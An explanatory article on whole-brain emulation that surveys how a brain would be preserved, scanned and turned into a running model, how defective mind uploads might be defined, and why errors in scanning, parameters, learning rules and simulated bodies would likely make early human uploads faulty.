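# Defective mind uploads: why early brain emulations might fail, and how many failures might come first

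## How a brain would be copied into software

A mind upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a running computer model that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain. A good enough model would have the person's memories and would think and act much as they did. Nobody has built one of a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists who work towards emulation mostly want a brain they can experiment on freely, for instance to test treatments for psychiatric illness. Others hope for a kind of survival after death, or expect large economic effects from minds that a computer can copy.

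The field's standard reference, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its central assumption is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If the inventory and the rules are both right, memory and personality should emerge from the model as they do from the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what neuroscience can now measure and model.

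### Simulation and emulation

A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same causal process. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report no memory of it.

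Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. The brain's state at time t is x(t). One rule, f, turns the present state and the incoming signals I into the next state, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with rules F and G simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain.

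This standard is probably impossible to meet strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the brain no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which an upload can pass even if it drifts from its original. The model's errors should be smaller than the brain's random noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

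### From preserved brain to running model

The first step is to preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to stop decay, and in one candidate method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, they then cool it for long storage. This preserves the wiring, and probably the proteins and other large molecules, but it ends all electrical activity, so an upload can recover only what the brain holds in its structure. Evidence from surgery suggests that this includes long-term memory and personality. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the review *Structural brain preservation* notes that both survive without major harm. Short-term memory is less likely to survive preservation, so an upload might not remember its original's last moments.

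The next step is to scan the brain at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, which is needed to tell apart individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Electron microscopes reach this resolution easily, but only on very thin slices, and a human brain would yield about 30 to 40 million of them, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The images show the tissue's structure but almost none of its chemistry. A newer alternative, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue 16 to 24 times. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out synapses, and fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins. The essay estimates that scanning a brain this way in one year would require around 16,000 microscopes, assuming that engineers can combine the method with faster optics. The raw images would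 fill roughly a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes.

Both methods are forms of destructive scanning, because the brain ends up in slices or in swollen gel. A non-destructive scan of a living brain would spare the original, but no known instrument is close to being able to do one. Functional MRI resolves details of about 100 micrometres, more than 6,000 times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy, a laser technique, resolves about one micrometre but reaches only a millimetre into the tissue. The LessWrong essay argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to do better, since petabytes of information would have to leave a living brain through some physical channel without damaging it. If an upload failed because a destructive scan had missed an important molecule, nobody could rescan the brain.

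Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron's branches through them to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Tracing programs tend to split one neuron into several pieces or fuse separate neurons together, and people correct these mistakes by hand. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that checking a single neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly and 40 hours or more for a mouse. At such rates, people could not proofread a human connectome, so this step must be automated. Automation is improving quickly. A tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025 cuts the human share of the work about eightyfold, and many experts expect proofreading to stop being an obstacle fairly soon.

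A connectome does not show how readily a neuron fires, how fast it recovers, how strong each synapse is, or how that strength changes with use. These values are the functional parameters, and even one simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of them. Modellers can record neurons in a living brain and tune the model until it fires in the same way. Without such recordings, they can infer the values from the structure and molecules of the scanned cells, using what they have learned from other brains. Recordings in humans cover only a tiny sample of cells, so most of a human upload's parameters would have to be inferred, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

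Neuroscientists are split on whether copying a brain into software would work. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them how likely it was that a well-preserved animal brain, together with recordings from other members of the species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40%. With detailed recordings from the animal's own brain cells, the median rose to 62%.

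A computer runs the model by repeatedly updating every neuron and synapse. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Schons estimates that this would take around 20,000 graphics processors, and moving data between them limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 processors at 1/120 of natural speed. They had to guess the connections from a coarse MRI scan, so their model tested feasibility but did not emulate any particular person's brain.

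Operators can pause an emulation, save a copy of it at that moment (a saved state), and restart it from that copy as often as they like, none of which is possible with a living brain. One attempt, meaning one scan turned into a model and started, can therefore include many runs. Each run lasts from a start to a pause or an end.

The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, either in a simulated world or through a robot. The interface has to turn light, sound and touch into nerve signals, turn the model's motor signals into speech and movement, and supply the hormones that a body sends to its brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough for accurate behaviour. Researchers can also use this last step to test the model by comparing what it does with what the original did.

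### How much detail the model needs

An emulator of an old computer copies the bits in memory and can ignore the exact voltages in the chip, because small electrical variations do not change the logic. Brain emulation depends on a similar cut-off, a level of detail below which the fine workings either do not affect the larger ones or affect them in ways that a simple rule can capture. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains have none either, whole-brain emulation is not feasible. The 2008 roadmap considered eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation.

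| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, with changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
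| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

The computing load rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, but less understanding is needed, because the mechanics of molecules are much better known than what a brain region does. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that at least the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9.

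It is still unclear how much detail a brain scan must capture. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory rests mainly on connections and synaptic strengths. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would, at least in some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. A scan may therefore have to capture finer detail than the finished model uses.

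The 2025 report sets a lower bar, which it calls a minimal brain emulation. As the online edition defines it, the model must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires but has no internal geometry, and
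- operate on the timescale at which real neurons fire, which is milliseconds.

To count as a "whole" brain, a model must include 90% of the neurons under the October 2025 text, or 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume under the online edition. A model that meets the threshold is only a candidate, and its fidelity, or how closely it matches the original, is measured separately.

The five conditions include neither learning nor the chemical signals, such as dopamine, that adjust how whole circuits work. A model could meet all five and never form a lasting memory, which would be a grave defect in an uploaded person. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) uses a stricter working definition that adds learning and these signals, along with a virtual body and neurons modelled in several compartments.

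### How far off a human emulation is

The gap is partly one of scale. The table below lists neuron counts from the report, the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded at single-cell resolution, and the state of the wiring maps.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded | Wiring mapped at synapse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | Whole nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
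| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 1% | Whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 2% | One cubic millimetre of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked |

The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, and there is still no convincing emulation of it, even though a computer of that decade could have run 300 simple model neurons. Modellers lack measurements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the report's short summary, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reached much the same conclusion about models of individual living people, according to The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect neural activity to remain harder to measure than wiring. Dead tissue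 can be imaged for years, so mapping a mammal's wiring depends mostly on money and machines, but recording every neuron in a living mammal is constrained by physical limits. They propose learning the link between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains.

Forecasts for a human emulation differ by many decades, partly because they are for different achievements. In January 2026, Schons estimated that the first would come in the late 2040s, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that a fly-sized brain is successfully emulated first. This would be a generic human brain, pieced together from many individuals' data. Schons regards copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step. The survey of neuroscientists, which ran from August to October 2024, asked about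 something closer to an upload, a model whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the original brain. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human one by 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125. In a 2025 snapshot, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073.

The survey and the Metaculus figure predate the rapid AI progress of 2026, and Schons's estimate predates most of it. Newer statements are not much more optimistic about human emulation. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still put the human brain a few decades away, with fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. The startup Eon Systems is an exception. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain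 within two years and a human brain eventually. The mouse plan is hard to reconcile with the state of the wiring maps, since Schons sees a path to a full mouse connectome in about five years and the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites an estimate of 10 to 15. A mouse model built before that connectome is finished would not meet the second condition on the report's list.

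Forecasts differ on how much AI will shorten the wait. Schons expects large gains at some steps but doubts that they will multiply across the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of work on tissue and the steps depend on one another. The LessWrong essay accepts those limits but estimates a much shorter wait. It assumes that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, already exists and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Analysis and proofreading would then cost almost nothing. The remaining physical work, which consists of experiments on neurons, trial emulations of mice, and the human scan, would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

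The two estimates are compatible because Schons is forecasting the progress of a few hundred specialists on modest budgets. The date of the first human upload may then depend less on neuroscience than on when such AI arrives and whether anyone then chooses to pay for the work. According to the essay, the AI should arrive within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The essay's one-year schedule leaves little time for checking. According to the essay, a cautious team might want to validate the method on monkeys before scanning a person, and long-term behaviour would be especially hard to test within the year.

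## What makes an upload defective

An upload is defective if it runs but is impaired, distorted, unstable or in distress because of how it was built or is run. If technicians ruin the tissue or cannot turn the scan into a working model, the attempt has failed without producing a defective upload. Problems that the original person already had, or would have developed anyway, do not count as defects.

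The standard for an upload is therefore the original person, not an average or ideal human. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring fidelity by comparing the person and the emulation on a battery of standardized tests. The emulation should match the person's results even where they are poor, so if the original had dyslexia, the upload should have it too.

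One can check a suspected defect by asking whether the original person would have ended up in the same state if they had lived on in the same circumstances. Differences no larger than those caused by the brain's own random noise do not count as defects.

### The Roadmap's success criteria

The 2008 roadmap lists success criteria for emulation in ascending levels. For each level, the right-hand column below adds an example of how an attempt could reach that level but no higher.

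| Level | What success requires | How an attempt could stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a certain size in the brain, with their properties and interactions | Nobody can scan a whole brain in that much detail |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of one whole brain | Software cannot tell what kind of synapse it is looking at |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model | The model runs but produces only noise |
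| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | The model wakes up but cannot learn |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity | The result is a capable person whom nobody recognises |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills | The upload remembers its life but cannot do its old job |
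| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role; at the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart | The upload behaves normally but feels nothing, or feels the wrong things |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original would have had | The upload is conscious but is someone else |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person | |

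Sandberg and Bostrom do not count the parts list, the scan or the database as emulations. They also leave the three highest criteria largely unexamined, because these are hard to measure and it is unclear how they relate to one another. An upload that met level 5 might or might not also meet them. The order of the levels is doubtful in places too, since a model with none of the original's memories could still hold a job, which would satisfy 6a without satisfying 5. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) question whether real projects would progress through these levels at all.

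A high level on the ladder does not guarantee a healthy upload. Level 5 requires the emulation's activity to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. A badly damaged upload could meet this requirement, much as a person with a severe brain injury still resembles their former self more than they resemble a stranger. The requirement to keep "most" memories and skills also allows large losses.

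### Bostrom's three grades

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorted emulations by how much of the original's mental functioning they preserve. A high-fidelity emulation keeps all the original's knowledge, skills, capacities and values. A distorted emulation can do mostly the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human. A generic emulation resembles an infant. It lacks the adult's memories and skills but can learn most of what a normal human can, and it may also be distorted. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, says a low-fidelity copy might be humanlike without being a copy of anyone in particular, or humanlike only in some of the tasks it can do.

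In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a cruder technology would probably produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieved a faithful copy.

The book is about routes to machine superintelligence, so its grades for emulations depend mainly on whether they can do intellectual work. An upload that did this work brilliantly but was always miserable could still get the top grade, high-fidelity, because the description of that grade does not mention wellbeing.

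A distorted emulation is defective unless the original had the same distortion. Whether a generic emulation is defective depends on what its makers were trying to do. If they scanned a volunteer who hoped to survive, it is defective because it has lost a lifetime of memories. Schons expects the first human emulation to be a typical human brain deliberately pieced together from many people's data. Such a model would not be an upload of anybody and would have lost no memories, so the sensible standard for it would be ordinary human health and development.

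### Five kinds of defect

The most complete failure is a model that runs but never produces coherent activity. *Superintelligence* compares this to an unconscious brain having a grand mal seizure. Bostrom thought correcting the last error might abruptly turn such a model into a coherent, wakeful mind, so its makers could be very close to success without knowing it.

Other uploads would wake up with memories or abilities missing. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg warned that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations". Linssen and Koene give the example of software that overlooks some of the synapses in a scan, which could erase or distort memories. The upload would seem to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. It might also be unable to form new lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by their learning horizon,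 which ranges from seconds to days to years. An upload in the middle of that scale might remember yesterday's conversation but never learn a new profession.

An upload can also lose ability through many small omissions. Linssen and Koene cite genetic studies that link intelligence to hundreds of locations in the genome, each with a tiny effect. Some of the genes involved affect how cells repair themselves or how the front of the brain breaks down dopamine. A model that left out many such details might keep every memory but think less well than the original.

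An upload could also have an altered personality or values. It might remember everything and reason as well as before, but care about different things. Bostrom's distorted emulations are extreme examples. A reckless upload of a cautious person would have changed too, even though recklessness is a normal human trait. Tests of memory or job performance could easily fail to detect such changes. Zanichelli and colleagues rate personality on a separate scale, from no traits through scattered traits to a complete profile.

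Some uploads might be sound at first and break down later. Linssen and Koene distinguish between faults that are in the model from the start and damage that builds up when an operator runs it for a long time at too low a fidelity. They suggest that the operator could be liable for that damage. They also warn that cheap, simplified emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature.

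A single mental breakdown is weak evidence that an upload is defective, because healthy people become mentally ill too. Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite figures showing that 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020, and 5.6% had a serious one. If perfectly made uploads had the same rates, about one in five would be mentally ill at some point in a given year. Several similar breakdowns soon after uploads start running would be much stronger evidence of a defect.

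The hardest defect to notice is distress that does not show in behaviour. This could happen if the parts of the model that produce pain worked but the parts that turn feelings into speech did not. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes.

A defective upload's components do not do the same job as the brain parts they replace, so its reports of its feelings could be wrong, just as its memory or moods are. A well-known argument suggests that reports and feelings could not differ so greatly, but it applies only to perfect copies. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with components that do exactly the same job. The person would go on describing their experience as before, and Chalmers finds it implausible that the experience could meanwhile fade without their noticing.

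### Three things that are not defects

A faithful copy of someone who is already ill is not defective. Krzanowski and Krzanowski identify two sources of mental disorder in an emulation: the original brain and mistakes made in copying it. An accurate copy of a dysfunctional brain would be dysfunctional. They argue that even an accurate copy of a healthy brain would share the human propensity for mental disorder, since mental functions are brain functions and the emulation reproduces all of them. The two sources could be hard to separate. If a volunteer had several episodes of depression and the upload is depressed, its makers would need a good record of the volunteer's health to know whether mistakes in the copying had contributed.

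A sane copy might also fail to be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave is uploaded without harm to his brain, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain should turn him into Dave.

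One reply is that a person survives as whichever successor is most closely related to them, so DigiDave (the upload) is Dave only if BioDave (the biological original) no longer exists. This makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many find unacceptable. Another reply is that DigiDave is Dave whether or not BioDave still exists. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. Brenner (2024) doubts that copying someone's mental states to a computer could move the person there.

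Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, thinks science might one day change the debate, and compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before genetics, people might reasonably have said that if a man acted as a child's father and everyone accepted him as the father, there was nothing more to know. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people care about. A theory of consciousness might likewise supply a further fact about uploads.

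If uploading fails to preserve identity, that failure would not help identify defective uploads, because it would affect flawless and damaged ones equally. A better scan would not prevent it. It would still be an excellent reason for a volunteer to refuse the procedure.

A defective upload can also be confused with a copy that behaves well but has no experience. As Chalmers describes them, biological theories of consciousness imply that no computer can be conscious, while functionalist theories, which he favours, imply that a computer can be conscious if its parts are organised in the right way. No existing instrument could settle the matter. Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, holds a view close to the biological one, that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system. Wang concludes that an unconscious upload would continue nothing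 worth continuing, and that a conscious one would have its own consciousness and would not be "me".

If the biological theories are right, every upload lacks experience, so this again does not separate good uploads from bad ones. The functionalist view raises a harder case, in which engineers replace some process with a shortcut that preserves behaviour but not the internal organisation that experience requires. The upload would then lack experience because of how they built the model, and a better model would fix this. Taken literally, the definition makes this a defect, arguably the worst one possible. It is still clearer to treat it as a separate question, because the other defects all affect a mind, and an upload without experience may not have one.

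### Four test cases

An upload that is cheerful and quick but remembers nothing from the ten years before the scan is defective if the original remembered those years. Calling it defective compares it with the original and doesn't imply anything about whether its life is worth living. The judgment is less clear when the gap is smaller. An upload that lacks only memories of the last few minutes before the scan has also lost something because of the procedure, but hardly anyone would call it defective. An upload with no memories at all would be a generic emulation in Bostrom's sense, and anyone who thinks survival depends on psychological continuity would doubt that it was the same person.

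**A copy that convinces the family but is in constant pain.** This upload meets level 6a of the ladder, since people who knew the original cannot tell the difference. It could also have all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values that Bostrom's top grade requires. It is still defective, unless the original lived with the same pain. Sandberg told Live Science that there would be no easy way to prove that software suffers, and that useful evidence might come from building a human emulation and asking whether it was in pain. Asking could work if the upload was hiding its pain to spare its family, but not if the fault that caused the pain also prevented the upload from reporting it.

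If a copy works for a week and then deteriorates, whether it counts as defective depends on the cause. If the model contained an error that took a week to have visible effects, the upload was defective from the start, even while it passed every test. If the operator caused the damage by running it too crudely, it became defective during the week, and a saved state from the first day would still be sound. If it developed an illness that the original would have developed too, it is ill but not defective. Restarting the saved state could help to tell these causes apart, but only if the operators changed something. As Kent notes, deterministic emulations that receive identical inputs run identically, so an exact repeat would end in the same breakdown whatever the cause. A week of normal behaviour also doesn't establish that an upload will be well in ten years, so calling one "sound" means little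 without saying for how long.

**A copy that is calmer and kinder than the original.** This is the hardest of the four cases. If the change came from an error, for instance in the circuits that produce fear, the upload is defective because its personality has been altered, even if it and everyone around it prefer the result. It would not be distorted in Bostrom's sense, because calm and kindness are human traits. They might also be wrong to see the change as an improvement, since a person who cannot feel fear may seem calm but fail to get out of danger.

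Other causes lead to different answers. The original may have been irritable because of a painful illness, and becoming kinder once the pain stops is a normal reaction. Or the makers may have changed the model on purpose. Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, and someone might ask for a similar change to their own upload. A change that the person chose looks more like medical treatment than a defect, but it still results from how the makers built the upload, so the definition does not settle this case. A change that the makers chose without asking would be easier to judge, because the original never agreed to become gentler.

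### Where the definition gives no clear verdict

There is no agreed point at which a difference from the original becomes an impairment. Linssen and Koene list many possible tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, but note that no standard battery exists and that it is often unclear which scores should count as adequate. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient. Two teams could therefore examine the same upload without error and still disagree about whether it was defective.

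The effects of becoming an upload are also hard to classify. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, and they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload starts, before these changes build up. A healthy mind might well grieve for its body. Asking how the original would have reacted does not help much, because nobody with a living brain can be in the same circumstances.

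Finally, an upload can suffer because of how others treat it. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an upload until someone pays a ransom. The original person would also have suffered under torture, so the upload is a crime victim whose mind may be working perfectly. A badly simulated body that makes an upload constantly nauseous is a defect, since the body is part of what the makers built. Isolation is harder to classify. If an operator ran an upload for months without company and it became desperate, the definition does not settle whether to blame its treatment or the way it was run.

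## Why the first human uploads would probably have faults

Someone can expect the first human uploads to be defective without believing that emulation is impossible or that its developers will be careless. Four premises are enough:

1. A working mind depends on very many values, such as the strengths of its synapses.
2. Early methods will get some of those values wrong.
3. Some errors damage a mind without stopping the model from running.
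4. Developers will run human emulations before they can rule such errors out.

If all four are true, at least some early uploads will be defective, though the defects could be minor or severe. Early methods will almost certainly make errors, and most of the dispute is about how much those errors would matter. Whether developers would run a human emulation while still unsure that it would work properly depends as much on human decisions as on facts about the brain.

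### How exact the values must be

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation including the currents inside each cell would have to track about 10<sup>16</sup> changing quantities. They cite a database of cortical neurons that lists 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties.

A healthy mind does not need any particular synapse to have a particular strength, although one person's memories might. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, points out that people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must build the rest of the body as well as the brain. So few genes cannot set a hundred trillion synapses one by one. Instead, a brain grows by general rules and then adjusts itself through experience. A healthy mind does need those rules to be right, because every cell of a given type follows them.

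So the premise holds only in a weaker form. An upload could probably tolerate many wrong values, provided that its functioning did not depend heavily on those particular values.

### Errors in preserving and scanning the brain

Damage would begin before the scan. The biologist PZ Myers has done extensive electron microscopy on zebrafish brains, which are a few hundred micrometres long. His *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012) reports that strong chemical fixatives take hundreds of milliseconds to work even on small samples, and that cells degenerate in the meantime. Slamming the tissue against a block cooled with liquid helium takes only 0.1 milliseconds, but it preserves cells very well only within 5 micrometres of the surface, and ice crystals disrupt the tissue by a depth of 20 micrometres. Myers concluded that a scan of a whole human brain would record "the dying brain".

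In a 2015 article quoted in *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015), the theoretical neuroscientist Kenneth Miller saw no reason in principle why uploading could not happen in the very far future, but thought the necessary details were probably far beyond what any current method could preserve.

Some of what Myers wants to preserve, such as the exact concentration of ions in every compartment of a cell, changes from moment to moment, and a mind can probably do without it. Sandberg and Bostrom note that patients cooled for surgery and people who nearly drowned in cold water have recovered after their brain activity stopped. Torn membranes and degraded proteins are a more serious problem. This damage would probably be patchy, because the fixative travels through the blood vessels and reaches some regions later than others.

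The next errors would be in the wiring. When researchers mapped the whole brain of a fly larva, manual proofreading suggested that they had missed some synapses. Linssen and Koene base their example of an upload with amnesia on this case. Running the reconstruction software for longer finds more synapses, but the gains diminish, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Software can also add synapses that the person never had.

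Cutting the brain into blocks destroys tissue along the edges. Sandberg and Bostrom described one machine that damaged strips up to 5 micrometres wide, and they thought such gaps might be the main source of lost data. A narrow gap can do more harm than its volume suggests, because a long axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, may cross many block edges. If the software joins the wrong ends at one of them, it connects the neuron to the wrong part of the brain.

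Where a larger volume is missing, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling it with generic neurons wired in a typical way. That might keep the network working, but the patch would contain nothing specific to the person. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that departures from the typical pattern may be especially important for reproducing an individual. Myers called a related difficulty the problem of "specificity" in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015).

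### Errors in turning the scan into a model

Sandberg and Bostrom consider estimating functional parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. They give the example of silent synapses, which do not pass on ordinary signals because their membranes lack AMPA receptors. A silent synapse looks like an active one under an electron microscope, so software that worked from shape alone would make it active in the emulation.

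A researcher known as Davidad, who has proposed a crash programme to upload people before 2040, expects a similar difficulty with the proteins in cell membranes that control electrical signals. In the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he guessed that there are at least dozens of importantly different kinds, and that a scan would have to measure the density of each kind throughout the brain. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle.

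Modellers might fill in missing parameters with averages from other brains, but an average can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is right. Fitting experiments have shown that different combinations of ion-channel strengths can produce the same firing. But the workable combinations fall in narrow, separate ranges, so the values still have to fit together precisely. Suppose a neuron fires normally only when two of its values multiply to 16. A cell with values of 2 and 8 works, and so does one with 8 and 2, but a cell with the average values, 5 and 5, does not, because they multiply to 25.

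The model also needs the brain's slower chemistry. An animal that tastes something new and becomes sick a few hours later learns to avoid that taste, but it does not learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites research that seems to explain this timing. A new taste starts two chemical changes in certain neurons 15 to 30 minutes later, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A model in which neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input would not reproduce this effect. Few people would mind an upload that could not learn to dislike a food, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes make it easier to use an idea that a person was considering three hours earlier, and an upload without them might be noticeably worse at difficult work.

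In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave informal estimates of which complications an emulation would have to include.

| Feature | Would an emulation need it? | Difficulty of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief changes in synaptic strength after repeated use | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
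| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemistry, including hormones | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and the regrowth of branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Possible | Minor |

Undiscovered substances could cause faults in early uploads despite their low difficulty ratings. A modulator may be easy to add once someone has found it, but until then nobody knows it is missing. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, scientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and one estimate predicted around 50 more transmitters. Because such substances affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include all of their interactions.

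Glia are harder to judge. They can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, but they act over seconds or longer. Davidad put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30%. Byrnes notes that some glia in the brain's clock switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm and influence when an animal is active. An upload with poorly modelled glia might therefore think normally for a few hours but sleep badly.

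### Errors that grow while the model runs

Learning rules determine how a synapse changes with use. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a model without them would be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. That failure would be obvious, but slightly wrong rules would be a subtler problem. About 200 chemical species take part in changing synapses, and published rules range from a simple formula to simulations of more than 30 substances. In 2008 there was no firm estimate of how complex a rule would have to be.

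Small mistakes in a learning rule can compound. If a faulty rule made one class of synapse 0.1% stronger each day, those synapses would be only 0.7% too strong after a week, which a test could easily miss, but 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have processes that bring runaway activity back towards normal, but an upload would have them only if its makers had modelled them correctly.

The computer also adds errors because it simulates the brain in discrete time steps. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. If both neurons fire within the same step, the model may lose their order. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend steps shorter than about 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, or around 0.1 milliseconds to capture the opening of ion channels. But halving the step roughly doubles the computation, and Linssen and Koene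 say modellers often choose the step length by rule of thumb.

Rounding could have a similar effect. Computers normally store such numbers in 64 bits, but some models save memory by using 8 bits or fewer. Eight bits allow 256 possible strengths for a synapse. If each lesson should strengthen the synapse by less than half of one level, and the software rounds to the nearest level, every change is lost and the upload doesn't learn the lesson, even after a thousand repetitions.

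More computing power would reduce both problems. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that modellers can make rounding errors smaller than the brain's natural noise. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that Sandberg and Bostrom underrate noise and the continuous way brains compute, and that even a very good replica would develop differently from its original over time. This divergence would make real faults harder to recognise, though it is not itself a defect.

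### The body, and Myers's objection

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulated body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body, but a new upload might still need time to learn to use it. Some control of movement is learned in the spinal cord, so an upload with a generic cord might be almost paralysed for months of subjective time while it adapted. An upload with no senses would be in trouble sooner, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days.

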